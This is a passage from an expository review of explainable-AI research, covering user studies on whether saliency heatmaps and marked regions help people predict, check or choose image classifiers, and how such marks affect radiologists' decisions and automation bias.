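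If a network first predicts the named signs and then computes the diagnosis from them, we can see which sign affected the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues also mark each sign differently. They highlight the areas without a mirror image for asymmetry, the outline for diameter, and the pixels that differ most from the lesion's average for colour. These marks come from fixed image-processing rules that the researchers used to guide the network's heatmaps during training, so they show where a sign is visible, but not necessarily what the network measured.

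Relations between parts are difficult to test with any method that covers parts of a picture. The birdwatcher mentioned the vireo's "longish tail", meaning long compared with the rest of the bird. Covering the tail tests how the classifier responds to a missing tail, but testing the relation requires shortening the tail and leaving it in view. Arrangement can be tested in a similar way, by cutting the picture into pieces and shuffling them. If the husky score stays high, the classifier probably wasn't relying on how the ears, eyes and muzzle are arranged. If the score falls, the cause could be the lost arrangement or the new edges between the pieces.

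A single region can mislead when a prediction depends on a count, even if each counted object has a clear location. Suppose a classifier labels a chest X-ray "metastatic cancer" if it contains at least three nodules, and this one has five. Any three of them form a minimal sufficient region, so there are ten such regions, all equally correct. Hiding any three leaves only two, so there are also ten minimal necessary regions. Covering one nodule at a time does not change the label, and Shapley values divide the score equally among all five. A person who saw all ten sufficient regions could work out the rule, because each contains three nodules, but a single circle around three nodules suggests that those three matter more than the other two.

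Overall colour, texture and lighting have no location. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro". To test such a classifier, one can change the property across the whole image, for instance by converting the photograph to neutral greys, and see whether the label changes.

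## Whether a circled region helps people judge a classifier

An explanation can leave a lot out and still be useful. Seeing which part of a picture drove a prediction might help someone predict what the classifier will do next, notice its mistakes, estimate how often it is right, or choose between two classifiers. Researchers have tested all four uses, and whether a circled region helps depends largely on the task.

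### What 68 user studies found

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies, nearly all of them experiments, in which people worked with heatmaps or similar marks computed from real networks. Müller looked only at measured performance, such as accuracy and speed, because people often rate an explanation highly even when it doesn't help them. Of the 47 studies that compared performance with and without the marks, 55% found that the marks improved performance, 70% found no effect and 30% found that they made it worse. The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes. A study in which the marks helped overall but hurt performance in one condition counts equally towards both, so the figures show that all three outcomes are common but not how large or consistent the effects are.

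The results look more consistent when grouped by task. In some tasks people judge the AI, for example by predicting its output or reporting whether it relied on a caption in the picture. In others they judge the picture with the AI's help, for example by naming a bird species. Heatmaps helped more often when people judged the AI, and most consistently when they had to detect that a network relied on something it shouldn't. They rarely helped people classify pictures, whether easy or hard, and didn't help in most experiments with doctors. But in two studies, people who saw heatmaps while learning to tell similar categories apart did better in a later test, although Pazzani and colleagues' students got no significant benefit from hand-drawn heatmaps of birds.

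Heatmaps helped people judge the AI mostly when its prediction was wrong, but helped them judge the picture only when the prediction was right. In the husky photograph, for example, a circle around the sled warns someone who is checking the classifier but doesn't help someone who wants to know the dog's breed. Several studies also found that heatmaps made people agree with the AI more often, including when it was wrong.

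Surprisingly, the quality of the heatmap often made little difference. In one experiment, people estimated ages from photographs of faces equally well with normal and distorted heatmaps. Müller argues that a heatmap can matter only if the task depends on knowing where to look. Anyone can find the wrinkles on a face, but the hard part is estimating an age from them. Experienced chess players choosing a move did need to know where to look, and the kind of heatmap mattered a great deal. One kind improved their choices, while two others made them worse by highlighting too few squares or too many.

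### Predicting what a network will do

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples and what the network had detected in them. Half also saw heatmaps for the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph they were judging, so participants had to apply what they learned from the examples to a new picture.

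Participants with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.045), but it was less than one extra correct answer out of 14. The researchers had deliberately included many photographs that the network got wrong. It was right on only six of the 14, but participants expected it to be right on about two thirds. When the network missed an animal, participants predicted the miss only 37% of the time. Someone who answered "it will detect one" every time would have been right on 10 photographs (71%), beating both groups without understanding the network at all.

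The heatmaps had a larger effect on what people noticed. When participants were asked what the network was sensitive to, 84% of the features named by those with heatmaps had a location in the image, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% in the other group. That group more often mentioned the background or colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps may lead people to neglect properties without a location, such as contrast and lighting.

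In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), participants also had to predict a network's output, but in three different situations:

- A network told huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias.
- Another network told apart leaves from two plant families that the participants didn't know and couldn't distinguish by shape.
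- ResNet50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when.

About 240 people took part in each experiment. They went through three rounds, each with five practice pictures that showed the network's answer and seven test pictures that didn't. Heatmaps appeared only during practice. One group saw heatmaps of whatever was visually conspicuous in the picture, computed without the network, to check whether any highlighting at all would make people pay more attention. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds:

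| Heatmap shown during practice | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Conspicuous areas, unrelated to the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient map | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM helped most with the biased network, and gradient maps and SmoothGrad did best on the leaves. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows which region mattered but not which property of that region. Snow and grass look so different that people can infer the classifier's rule from a highlighted background, whereas the ears of two fox species look much alike.

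To test this idea, they compared the highlighted areas in the two classes using software that approximates human judgements of visual similarity. The more alike these areas looked, the less the heatmaps helped. Faithfulness, measured with a deletion test, didn't predict usefulness. If anything, the most faithful methods tended to be slightly less useful. The similarity result fits the theory well, but it comes from only three tasks. The tasks also differed in the network, the subject and what participants already knew, and any of these differences could have contributed to the failure with the foxes.

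### Spotting mistakes

People who use a classifier often have to decide whether to accept its answer. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen showed 320 members of the public a picture with the label and confidence score from the ResNet-34 network, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants saw only this, while others also saw either a heatmap or the three most similar training pictures that had the predicted label. For comparison, a simple program accepted a label whenever the network's confidence was above a threshold.

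The researchers weighted the results to reflect how often each kind of picture occurs in practice. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the program was right 80.8% of the time, people who saw only the confidence score 84.8%, and people who also saw a heatmap up to 88.8%. But one of the heatmaps came from a separate network that finds the most prominent object and uses no information about ResNet-34. People who saw this heatmap also beat the program by at least six points. The heatmap may have helped by drawing attention to the object or by making people more suspicious, since this group rejected labels more often than the others. The gain therefore isn't evidence that people learned what ResNet-34 bases its predictions on.

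On photographs of 120 dog breeds, the classifier was right 81.1% of the time. People did worse, whether they saw heatmaps or only the confidence score. Few people know what distinguishes similar breeds, so a highlighted dog gives them little to check the label against. Showing people similar pictures raised accuracy to 82.9%, but this result depended on the mix of photographs. In the full test, a third of the pictures had correct labels, a third had ordinary mistakes, and the researchers had altered the other third to fool the classifier. On that test, people who saw similar pictures scored 57.2%, compared with 61.7% for those who saw only the confidence score.

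In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed online workers a misclassified picture with its correct label and asked them to pick the network's wrong label from five options. Some workers also saw five heatmaps from three methods. In the first experiment, heatmaps lowered accuracy from 81% to 73%. In the second, separate groups of workers saw the same 200 pictures, and heatmaps lowered accuracy from 73% to 63%.

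The task explains part of this result. The four other options were random ImageNet labels, so when the network had confused two similar-looking things, only one option was likely to resemble the picture. Workers without heatmaps were right in 84% of these cases and those with heatmaps in 66%, perhaps because the heatmaps distracted them from the obvious answer. Heatmaps also lowered accuracy when the setting had misled the network, as when it labelled a bathroom without a curtain "shower curtain". Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped people notice a classifier's reliance on the background, but their participants saw the same bias in many pictures. A heatmap of a single mistake may not be enough for people to recognize such a bias.

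### Choosing a model with an ideal highlight

If heatmaps don't help, the method that made them may be at fault, or people may not be able to use highlighted regions for the task. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tried to tell these possibilities apart with an "oracle", a highlight they designed to reveal the answer.

Participants with some experience in machine learning compared two networks meant to detect trains and buses. One was trained on correctly labelled pictures, and the other on pictures in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled "train or bus". For each new picture, participants chose which network was more likely to be right. The oracle highlighted a vehicle if the network predicted a train or bus, and some other object if it didn't. If both networks gave the same answer, the more confident one got the brighter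 highlight. The difference between the two highlights always indicated the correct choice, but nobody told the participants the rule.

People were right 67.8% of the time without an explanation and 75.6% of the time when they had the oracle throughout. In another task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a network's answer. The oracle was only a rough guide to the correct prediction, and accuracy was 56.9% without it and 68.1% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the oracle helped people describe the networks. Five of the 12 participants who saw it mentioned that one network mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with one of the six who saw no explanation.

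The study was too small to rule out a benefit from the oracle. Its 43 participants were split into seven groups of about six, so a real gain of eight or eleven points could easily have gone undetected. The reported margins of error, about ten points either way, also appear to treat every answer as independent, although each person gave 12 to 15. The mistakes people made with the oracle are more informative. They still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, even though the highlights contained the answer to every picture. A region can therefore contain all the information someone needs without that person knowing how to read it.

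### How accurate a highlight has to be

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied how accurately a highlight marked what a simulated AI had used. Earlier experiments had mostly compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, or compared real methods that differed in appearance as well as faithfulness. The study used curves instead of pictures because people can recognize a dog without any explanation, which makes it hard to tell what they learned from a heatmap.

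Each curve had 200 points and wobbled at random. The researchers added a peak or a valley 30 points long somewhere along it. The AI labelled the curve "A" for a peak and "B" for a valley, but the random wobbles were about as large, so the added part was hard to find by eye. A heatmap marked a stretch of the curve, showing where to look but not whether the answer was A or B. The researchers drew the heatmaps themselves and used no real classifier, so the experiment is evidence about people and not about any explanation method.

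The researchers split the 200 participants into four groups. In one, the highlighted stretch coincided with the added peak or valley. In the other three, it was shifted sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the peak or valley. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's label for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap | Participants | Correct predictions | Described the AI's rule correctly |
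|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. It dropped little further between 70% and 55%, because people were already close to guessing at 70%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The best estimate is a loss of 6.6 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. This matters for anyone choosing between explanation methods, because Baer and colleagues consider differences of this size plausible between real methods.

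The averages don't show how sharply participants were split. With perfect highlights, 23 of the 51 got at least 80% of the test curves right, while many others stayed near 50%. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. So less accurate highlights mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, and many people were still guessing even with perfect ones. Some participants evidently focused only on the highlight, since 23 people across the four groups described the coloured area but not the curve under it when asked what pattern the AI used.

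Predicting the AI well didn't always mean understanding it. Of the 23 people who did well with perfect highlights, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have found an abstract curve hard to put into words. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 70% group, 40% said they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the 55% group, although their predictions were barely better than chance.

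A highlight covering 70% of the right place was almost worthless, possibly because participants learned from the same shifted highlights on which they were later tested. Someone who already knew to look for a peak or valley might have coped better with a highlight that was slightly off. Such errors could also matter less in photographs, since a viewer who sees a circle around half of a dog's head can guess that the whole head was meant. But that guess relies on what the viewer expects a classifier to use, and it would be wrong if the classifier had used the snow beside the head. Every group saw some kind of highlight, so the experiment can't show whether the poor ones misled people or were just uninformative.

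### Whether automatic scores predict usefulness

Researchers usually choose between explanation methods with automatic measures, such as deletion scores, because experiments with people are slow and expensive. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) used both to compare Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* They randomly assigned one method to each of 166 participants, who were mostly graduates in information or communication technology. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three pictures with heatmaps. They then estimated what percentage of pictures in the class ResNet50 labelled correctly, and predicted which of six more pictures it would label correctly.

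The estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. Both differences from Grad-CAM were statistically significant. People misjudged individual pictures in 37% of cases with Grad-CAM, 39% with guided backpropagation and 40% with LIME, and only the difference between Grad-CAM and LIME was significant. Trust and satisfaction were about the same in all three groups, so those ratings would not have revealed the most useful method. No group worked without heatmaps, so the results can be used to compare the methods but not to tell whether any of them helped.

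The automatic measures favoured a different method. Guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven, including deletion, where it scored 0.069 against about 0.127 for each of the others. It also had the largest share of its importance inside the boxes people had drawn around the objects. Yet it failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test. Grad-CAM led on insertion and on one measure of how concise a heatmap is.

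Kares and colleagues also tested whether people made better estimates for classes whose heatmaps scored well. The answer varied by measure and by method:

- Better deletion scores went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, but not significantly for Grad-CAM.
- Better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME.
- Heatmaps that lay more within the object boxes went with better estimates for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation.
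- Heatmaps that changed more when the picture changed slightly, normally considered a weakness, went with better estimates for Grad-CAM and LIME.

These relationships are less certain than their significance levels suggest, because they rest on only 12 classes and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. If a class was easy to judge for some other reason and also happened to have good deletion scores, dozens of participants would reproduce the same coincidence. The two measures of conciseness also rank the three methods in exactly opposite orders. One of the scales may have been read backwards, which would make some of the surprising results expected.

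Location scores predicted people's accuracy less well in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. For Grad-CAM on ordinary pictures, the correlation between a heatmap's overlap with the object and people's accuracy was 0.22. For dogs, and for the other heatmap method they tested, correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. People often judged a label correctly when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could see the object for themselves. In the experiment with curves, where people couldn't do this, accuracy depended on the position of the highlight. Automatic scores may therefore be a better guide when people have only the highlight to rely on, but no experiment has compared the two situations directly.

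### What a result of "no effect" can show

Researchers may find no significant effect because there is none or because their experiment was too small to detect it. Baer and colleagues calculated in advance that 50 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. By the same formula, groups of six, as in the oracle experiment, would have an 80% chance only if the difference were about 25 points. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers have to decide how large an effect would matter and then rule out anything larger. Baer and colleagues set this limit at ten points, so they could conclude that accuracy didn't fall meaningfully between 70% and 55% overlap. Only about half of the studies in Müller's review reported any statistical tests of people's performance.

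An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects. If heatmaps make people agree with a classifier more often, they will do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong. In a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, the gains and losses may cancel out. With a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the same heatmaps would look helpful even if they had only made people more trusting. Researchers therefore need to report results for correct and incorrect predictions separately.

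The choice of comparison can make heatmaps look better or worse than they are. In one study that Müller describes, people chose among four predictions labelled only "class 1" to "class 4", each with its own heatmap. They did better than random guessing, but they had only the heatmaps to tell the options apart. In the 25 studies that compared heatmaps with another kind of explanation or an extended version, heatmaps did worse 76% of the time, but researchers often designed these studies to show the advantages of a new method.

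Most participants also had very little practice. Those in Colin and colleagues' study saw 15 examples before the last test, and those in Im and colleagues' saw 32. Someone who maintains a classifier may look at thousands of heatmaps over several months and can test a suspicion by changing pictures and running the model again. In interviews that Müller reviews, developers said that heatmaps helped them form and check such suspicions, although some stopped looking once they had found one apparent problem. Short experiments with people new to the system can't measure that kind of use, and we don't know from interviews alone whether the developers would have found fewer faults without the heatmaps.

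## How circled regions affect medical decisions

Most experiments that test marked images on working experts come from medicine. According to a caption in Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*, one commercial program for mammograms, the breast X-rays used in cancer screening, circles suspicious soft tissue and draws diamonds around calcium deposits. The program also scores how suspicious each region is. A detector produces its circles, whereas other experiments use heatmaps measured from a classifier, or boxes and arrows that researchers made themselves and presented as an AI's work.

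A circled region can change a doctor's decision by drawing attention to part of the image, by making the AI's advice more persuasive, or by drawing attention away from the rest of the image. Suppose an AI labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia" and circles a shadow in the left lung. The circle may help a doctor who would have overlooked the shadow. It may also persuade a doctor who had seen the shadow and thought it harmless. Either doctor may then miss a small tumour in the right lung.

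### Directing the eye

In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues recorded the eye movements of three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes. The researchers took the correct boxes from annotations supplied with the images and placed the wrong ones by hand on things that people often mistake for tumours, such as overlapping ribs. The radiologists believed that the boxes came from an AI.

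On the 96 X-rays with a correctly boxed nodule or mass, the three radiologists looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner when the box was visible. All three also recognized more of these lesions, and the least accurate radiologist improved from 63.5% to 85.4%.

The radiologists found the lesion sooner with boxes, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on each X-ray and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding fast and verifying thoroughly. But the radiologists always read the X-rays with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later. They may have been quicker the second time because they knew the task, which makes it less certain that the boxes caused the extra searching.

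Jessie Gommers and colleagues found a different pattern when they tested the program with the circles and diamonds on 150 mammograms, half from women with cancer. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), they report that radiologists with AI support detected cancer more accurately, looked longer at suspicious areas and spent less time on the rest of the breast. They call this a more efficient search but acknowledge, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, that directing radiologists' attention this way may raise concerns about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it.

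Both experiments suggest that a correct mark draws attention to the right place, but their results differ on how it affects the reading of the rest of the image. The type of image and the order of the readings may explain the difference, but three radiologists are too few to tell.

### Cancers without a mark

Spending less time on the rest of the breast is a risk only if the AI has missed a cancer there. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested the effect of AI errors with a sham AI whose answers they had chosen. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The sham AI labelled every X-ray "normal" or "abnormal" and was wrong about 12. It called four cancers normal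 and eight healthy patients abnormal.

Six radiologists took part, but the researchers excluded one who had seen through the cover story. They told the others in some sessions that the AI's results would stay on file, and in another that they would delete them. In the last session, a box made for the experiment surrounded the suspicious area whenever the AI said "abnormal". The table shows the errors on the 12 images that the AI got wrong:

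| Session | Cancers missed after the AI said "normal" | Healthy patients sent for a CT after the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (always first) | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Label only, result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Label only, result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Label and boxes, result kept on file (always last) | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The figures in the first row are for the same images, read without any AI label.

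Radiologists missed fewer cancers with boxes than with labels alone (20.7% against 33.0%), a statistically significant difference. The missed cancers had no box in any session, because the AI had called those images normal, so the boxes can't have helped by pointing at them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on the other images, which left them more energy to search the ones the AI had called normal.

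A simpler explanation is the order of the sessions. The radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time when the boxes appeared, so practice or growing distrust of the AI could have reduced the misses. The sample is also small, with four cancers and five radiologists giving 20 readings per session, and the 95% confidence interval for the 20.7% runs from 9.4% to 39.6%.

The radiologists' misses rose most in a session with no marks, so the word "normal" alone was enough to mislead them, even though they had found nearly all of these cancers on their own. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that they relied too much on advice, but not that boxes drew their attention away from unmarked areas.

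A study of a commercial detector provides a more direct test. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with Lunit's software, which outlined every area it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. Taib, Yan Chen and colleagues published the full study in *Radiology* in July 2026.

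The test included 14 cancers that the software failed to mark. The median reader caught 71% of them without AI and 39% with it. Readers also fixed their gaze on a point less often in these cases, 0.44 times per second compared with 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers, who attribute the undetected lesions to reduced search effort and fewer pauses.

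The change in gaze looks too small to explain such a large drop by itself. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for images without marks, and over that time the change comes to less than one fixation. The change may have been larger where the cancer was, which an average over the whole image would not show. But readers may also have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. A reminder to look everywhere would not prevent that error, because it would come from misplaced trust in the AI's judgement.

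Averages can also hide large differences between people. Matsumoto and colleagues included 12 X-rays with a lesion but no box. One of their three radiologists recognized eight of these lesions without boxes, but only two in the session with boxes. The other two did slightly better in the session with boxes, going from seven to eight and from five to seven. The radiologist who did worse had agreed with the display on about 95% of all the X-rays, compared with 71% and 77% for the others, and typically spent only about five seconds on each. The accuracy of someone who reads this way depends the most on whether the lesions are boxed correctly.

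The problem is older than deep learning. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment with earlier detection software for mammograms. Readers without the software recognized 46% of the cancers it missed, while a separate group using it recognized only 21% of them.

### Making advice more persuasive

A doctor who has already examined the right area may still change a diagnosis because of a mark on the image. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians chest X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Some X-rays also had arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on. A radiologist on the research team placed the arrows, but the team told the physicians only that the advice came from an AI or from an experienced colleague.

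Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who read X-rays without a radiologist's training. Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Radiologists were already right about nine times in ten, so they had little room to improve.

But every suggested diagnosis in this experiment was correct, and the researchers counted a physician's answer as accurate if it agreed with the suggestion. The result would have been the same whether the arrows helped physicians see the disease or merely made them more willing to agree. To distinguish these effects, the experiment would have needed to include wrong suggestions.

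Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some physicians saw a box around the abnormality. Others saw a typical X-ray from an earlier case with the diagnosis the AI was suggesting. Radiologists on the team had prepared both, so neither came from a classifier. The Radiological Society of North America describes the experiment in *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*.

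When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes were correct 92.8% of the time and those shown earlier cases 85.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Physicians shown boxes also spent less time considering the advice and accepted it faster, whether or not it was correct.

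The physicians' quick agreement with wrong advice supports the idea that boxes persuade, because it can't come from seeing the disease more clearly. Every physician received some kind of explanation, so the result doesn't show how persuasive boxes are compared with advice given without an explanation.

### Heatmaps from real models

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each: 20 with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. They used Grad-CAM to compute the heatmaps from the same model that generated the written explanations. They selected the images so that the AI was right 70% of the time.

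Across all the images, the four displays made no significant difference. But when the AI was wrong, people's accuracy with text alone was 6.2 points lower than with heatmaps and 7.3 points lower than with text and heatmaps together. People apparently found fluent text more persuasive than heatmaps.

Heatmaps could still mislead people. Three radiologists had rated how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct. Some wrong diagnoses came with highly rated heatmaps, and some correct diagnoses came with poorly rated ones. In these cases, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with a heatmap than with no explanation. People seem to have judged the diagnosis partly by whether the heatmap highlighted a sensible area.

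That can go wrong even with a faithful heatmap, because a model may rely on the correct part of the lung but mistake one disease for another. The radiologists rated clinical correctness, not faithfulness, so the experiment can't show how often this happened.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether a heatmap that highlights a clearly irrelevant place helps clinicians recognize a bad model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, using case descriptions that included a chest X-ray. Some of the AI models in the study were reasonably accurate. The researchers had deliberately biased others, for example to predict pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. The heatmaps computed from this age-biased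 model highlighted features outside the lungs, such as the bones, whose density changes with age.

Without AI, participants were correct about 73% of the time. The accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps. Heatmaps reduced that loss to about 9 points, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data*.

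To use such a heatmap, a clinician had to notice that the marked area was irrelevant, conclude that the model was unreliable and ignore its advice. Each participant saw just three predictions from biased models, mixed with three from accurate ones, and had to diagnose a patient at the same time. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

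Filippo Pesapane and colleagues (2026), breast radiologists in Milan, got a more encouraging result, which AuntMinnieEurope describes in *AI can mislead radiologists*. They had six radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with it, and finally with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the model. In 30% of the cases, the researchers shifted the AI's recommendation by one category on the scale that radiologists use to grade suspicion. When readers saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned a correct first impression in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. The least experienced readers improved most.

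This conflicts with the idea that heatmaps make wrong advice more persuasive. Unlike most of Jabbour and colleagues' participants, the readers specialized in the images they judged, so they may have been better at recognizing a heatmap that didn't fit. But the heatmap session came last here too, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

How the errors arose also matters. The researchers altered the recommendations and left the model unchanged. If the heatmaps still showed the evidence for the original recommendations, they would often have contradicted the altered ones, and a careful reader could have noticed. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap is generated for the mistaken recommendation. A test with real errors would show whether the benefit holds. Despite the result, Pesapane warns trainees in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads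 too?* that a heatmap can make an incorrect assessment more convincing.

In other experiments, heatmaps changed little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) counted 13 studies that measured whether explanations of various kinds improved medical decisions. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found a decline.

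### Marks on healthy tissue

False marks are a different test of whether marks persuade doctors, because a doctor can inspect the marked place and reject the mark. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without a detection program's marks. When scans had a false mark, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the program, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the program.

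In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, false alarms rose from 51.4% to more than 80% when the sham AI called a healthy patient abnormal. The label caused most of this increase. With an added box in the wrong place, false alarms were slightly lower than with the label alone, but the difference was not significant.

Taib and colleagues found the reverse. Of 14 healthy cases that the AI had falsely marked, the median reader correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie shows one of these mammograms, on which the AI had marked three places. Six of the ten readers marked something on it as suspicious without AI, and two did with AI.

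The scores may explain why false marks had opposite effects. Bernstein's radiologists saw the word "abnormal", whereas the three marks on the mammogram had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. A reader who was worried about an area could take a low score as reassurance. If so, the readers were still following the AI, which happened to lead them towards the right answer.

Another possible explanation is that readers had become more reluctant to call women back for further tests by the second round, when they always used the AI. This would explain why they both missed more cancers and cleared more healthy patients. However, their eye movements changed only in cases where the AI was wrong, which we would not expect from a general change of habit. Having half of the readers start with the AI would have separated the two explanations.

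Experience seems to protect people better against a false mark than against a wrong grade for the whole image. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggested grade was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The experiment did not compare advice with and without a mark, so it measures the effect of the suggestion itself. An expert can see that a marked blood vessel is normal, but a grade for the whole image doesn't identify a specific place to check.

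### What doctors prefer

In May 2026, Wagner and Schlippe, in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, reported how 28 physicians and five medical students rated various explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses. The heatmaps came from classification software. The researchers added the boxes to the images, following a published method for locating disease. Participants rated each kind of explanation from 1 to 5:

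| Explanation | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Box and written report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Boxes did better than heatmaps on all four questions, and heatmaps did worse than no explanation on three of them. Wagner and Schlippe point out that a box resembles the marks people make themselves. A box also gives a clear place to check, whereas a heatmap leaves the viewer to decide where the important area ends. Doctors may prefer the box because it spares them that decision.

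The comparison isn't entirely fair to heatmaps. In Wagner and Schlippe's printed examples, the box and the heatmap appear on different X-rays with different diagnoses, so the ratings may partly reflect differences between the cases. Participants also saw one correct and one incorrect diagnosis with each kind of explanation, and half of them trusted the incorrect ones. They made the most false diagnoses with heatmaps. Even with their favourite combination, a box and a report, 32% of their diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

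Kayser and colleagues' participants also disliked heatmaps, but their results show why ratings are a poor guide to safety. They ranked text explanations first and heatmaps last, behind no explanation at all. On average, they thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. Yet text explanations led them to accept the most wrong advice. Their low opinion of heatmaps may even have helped by making them more willing to overrule the AI.

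Circled regions also help less when part of the decision can't be tied to a place in the image. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists discussed an AI that determines how far a cancer has spread. Circled regions helped them verify individual lesions and notice when the AI had got one wrong. But the regions did not help them check how the AI had combined the lesions into a stage, which depends on the tumour's size, which lymph nodes the cancer has reached and whether it has spread to other organs.

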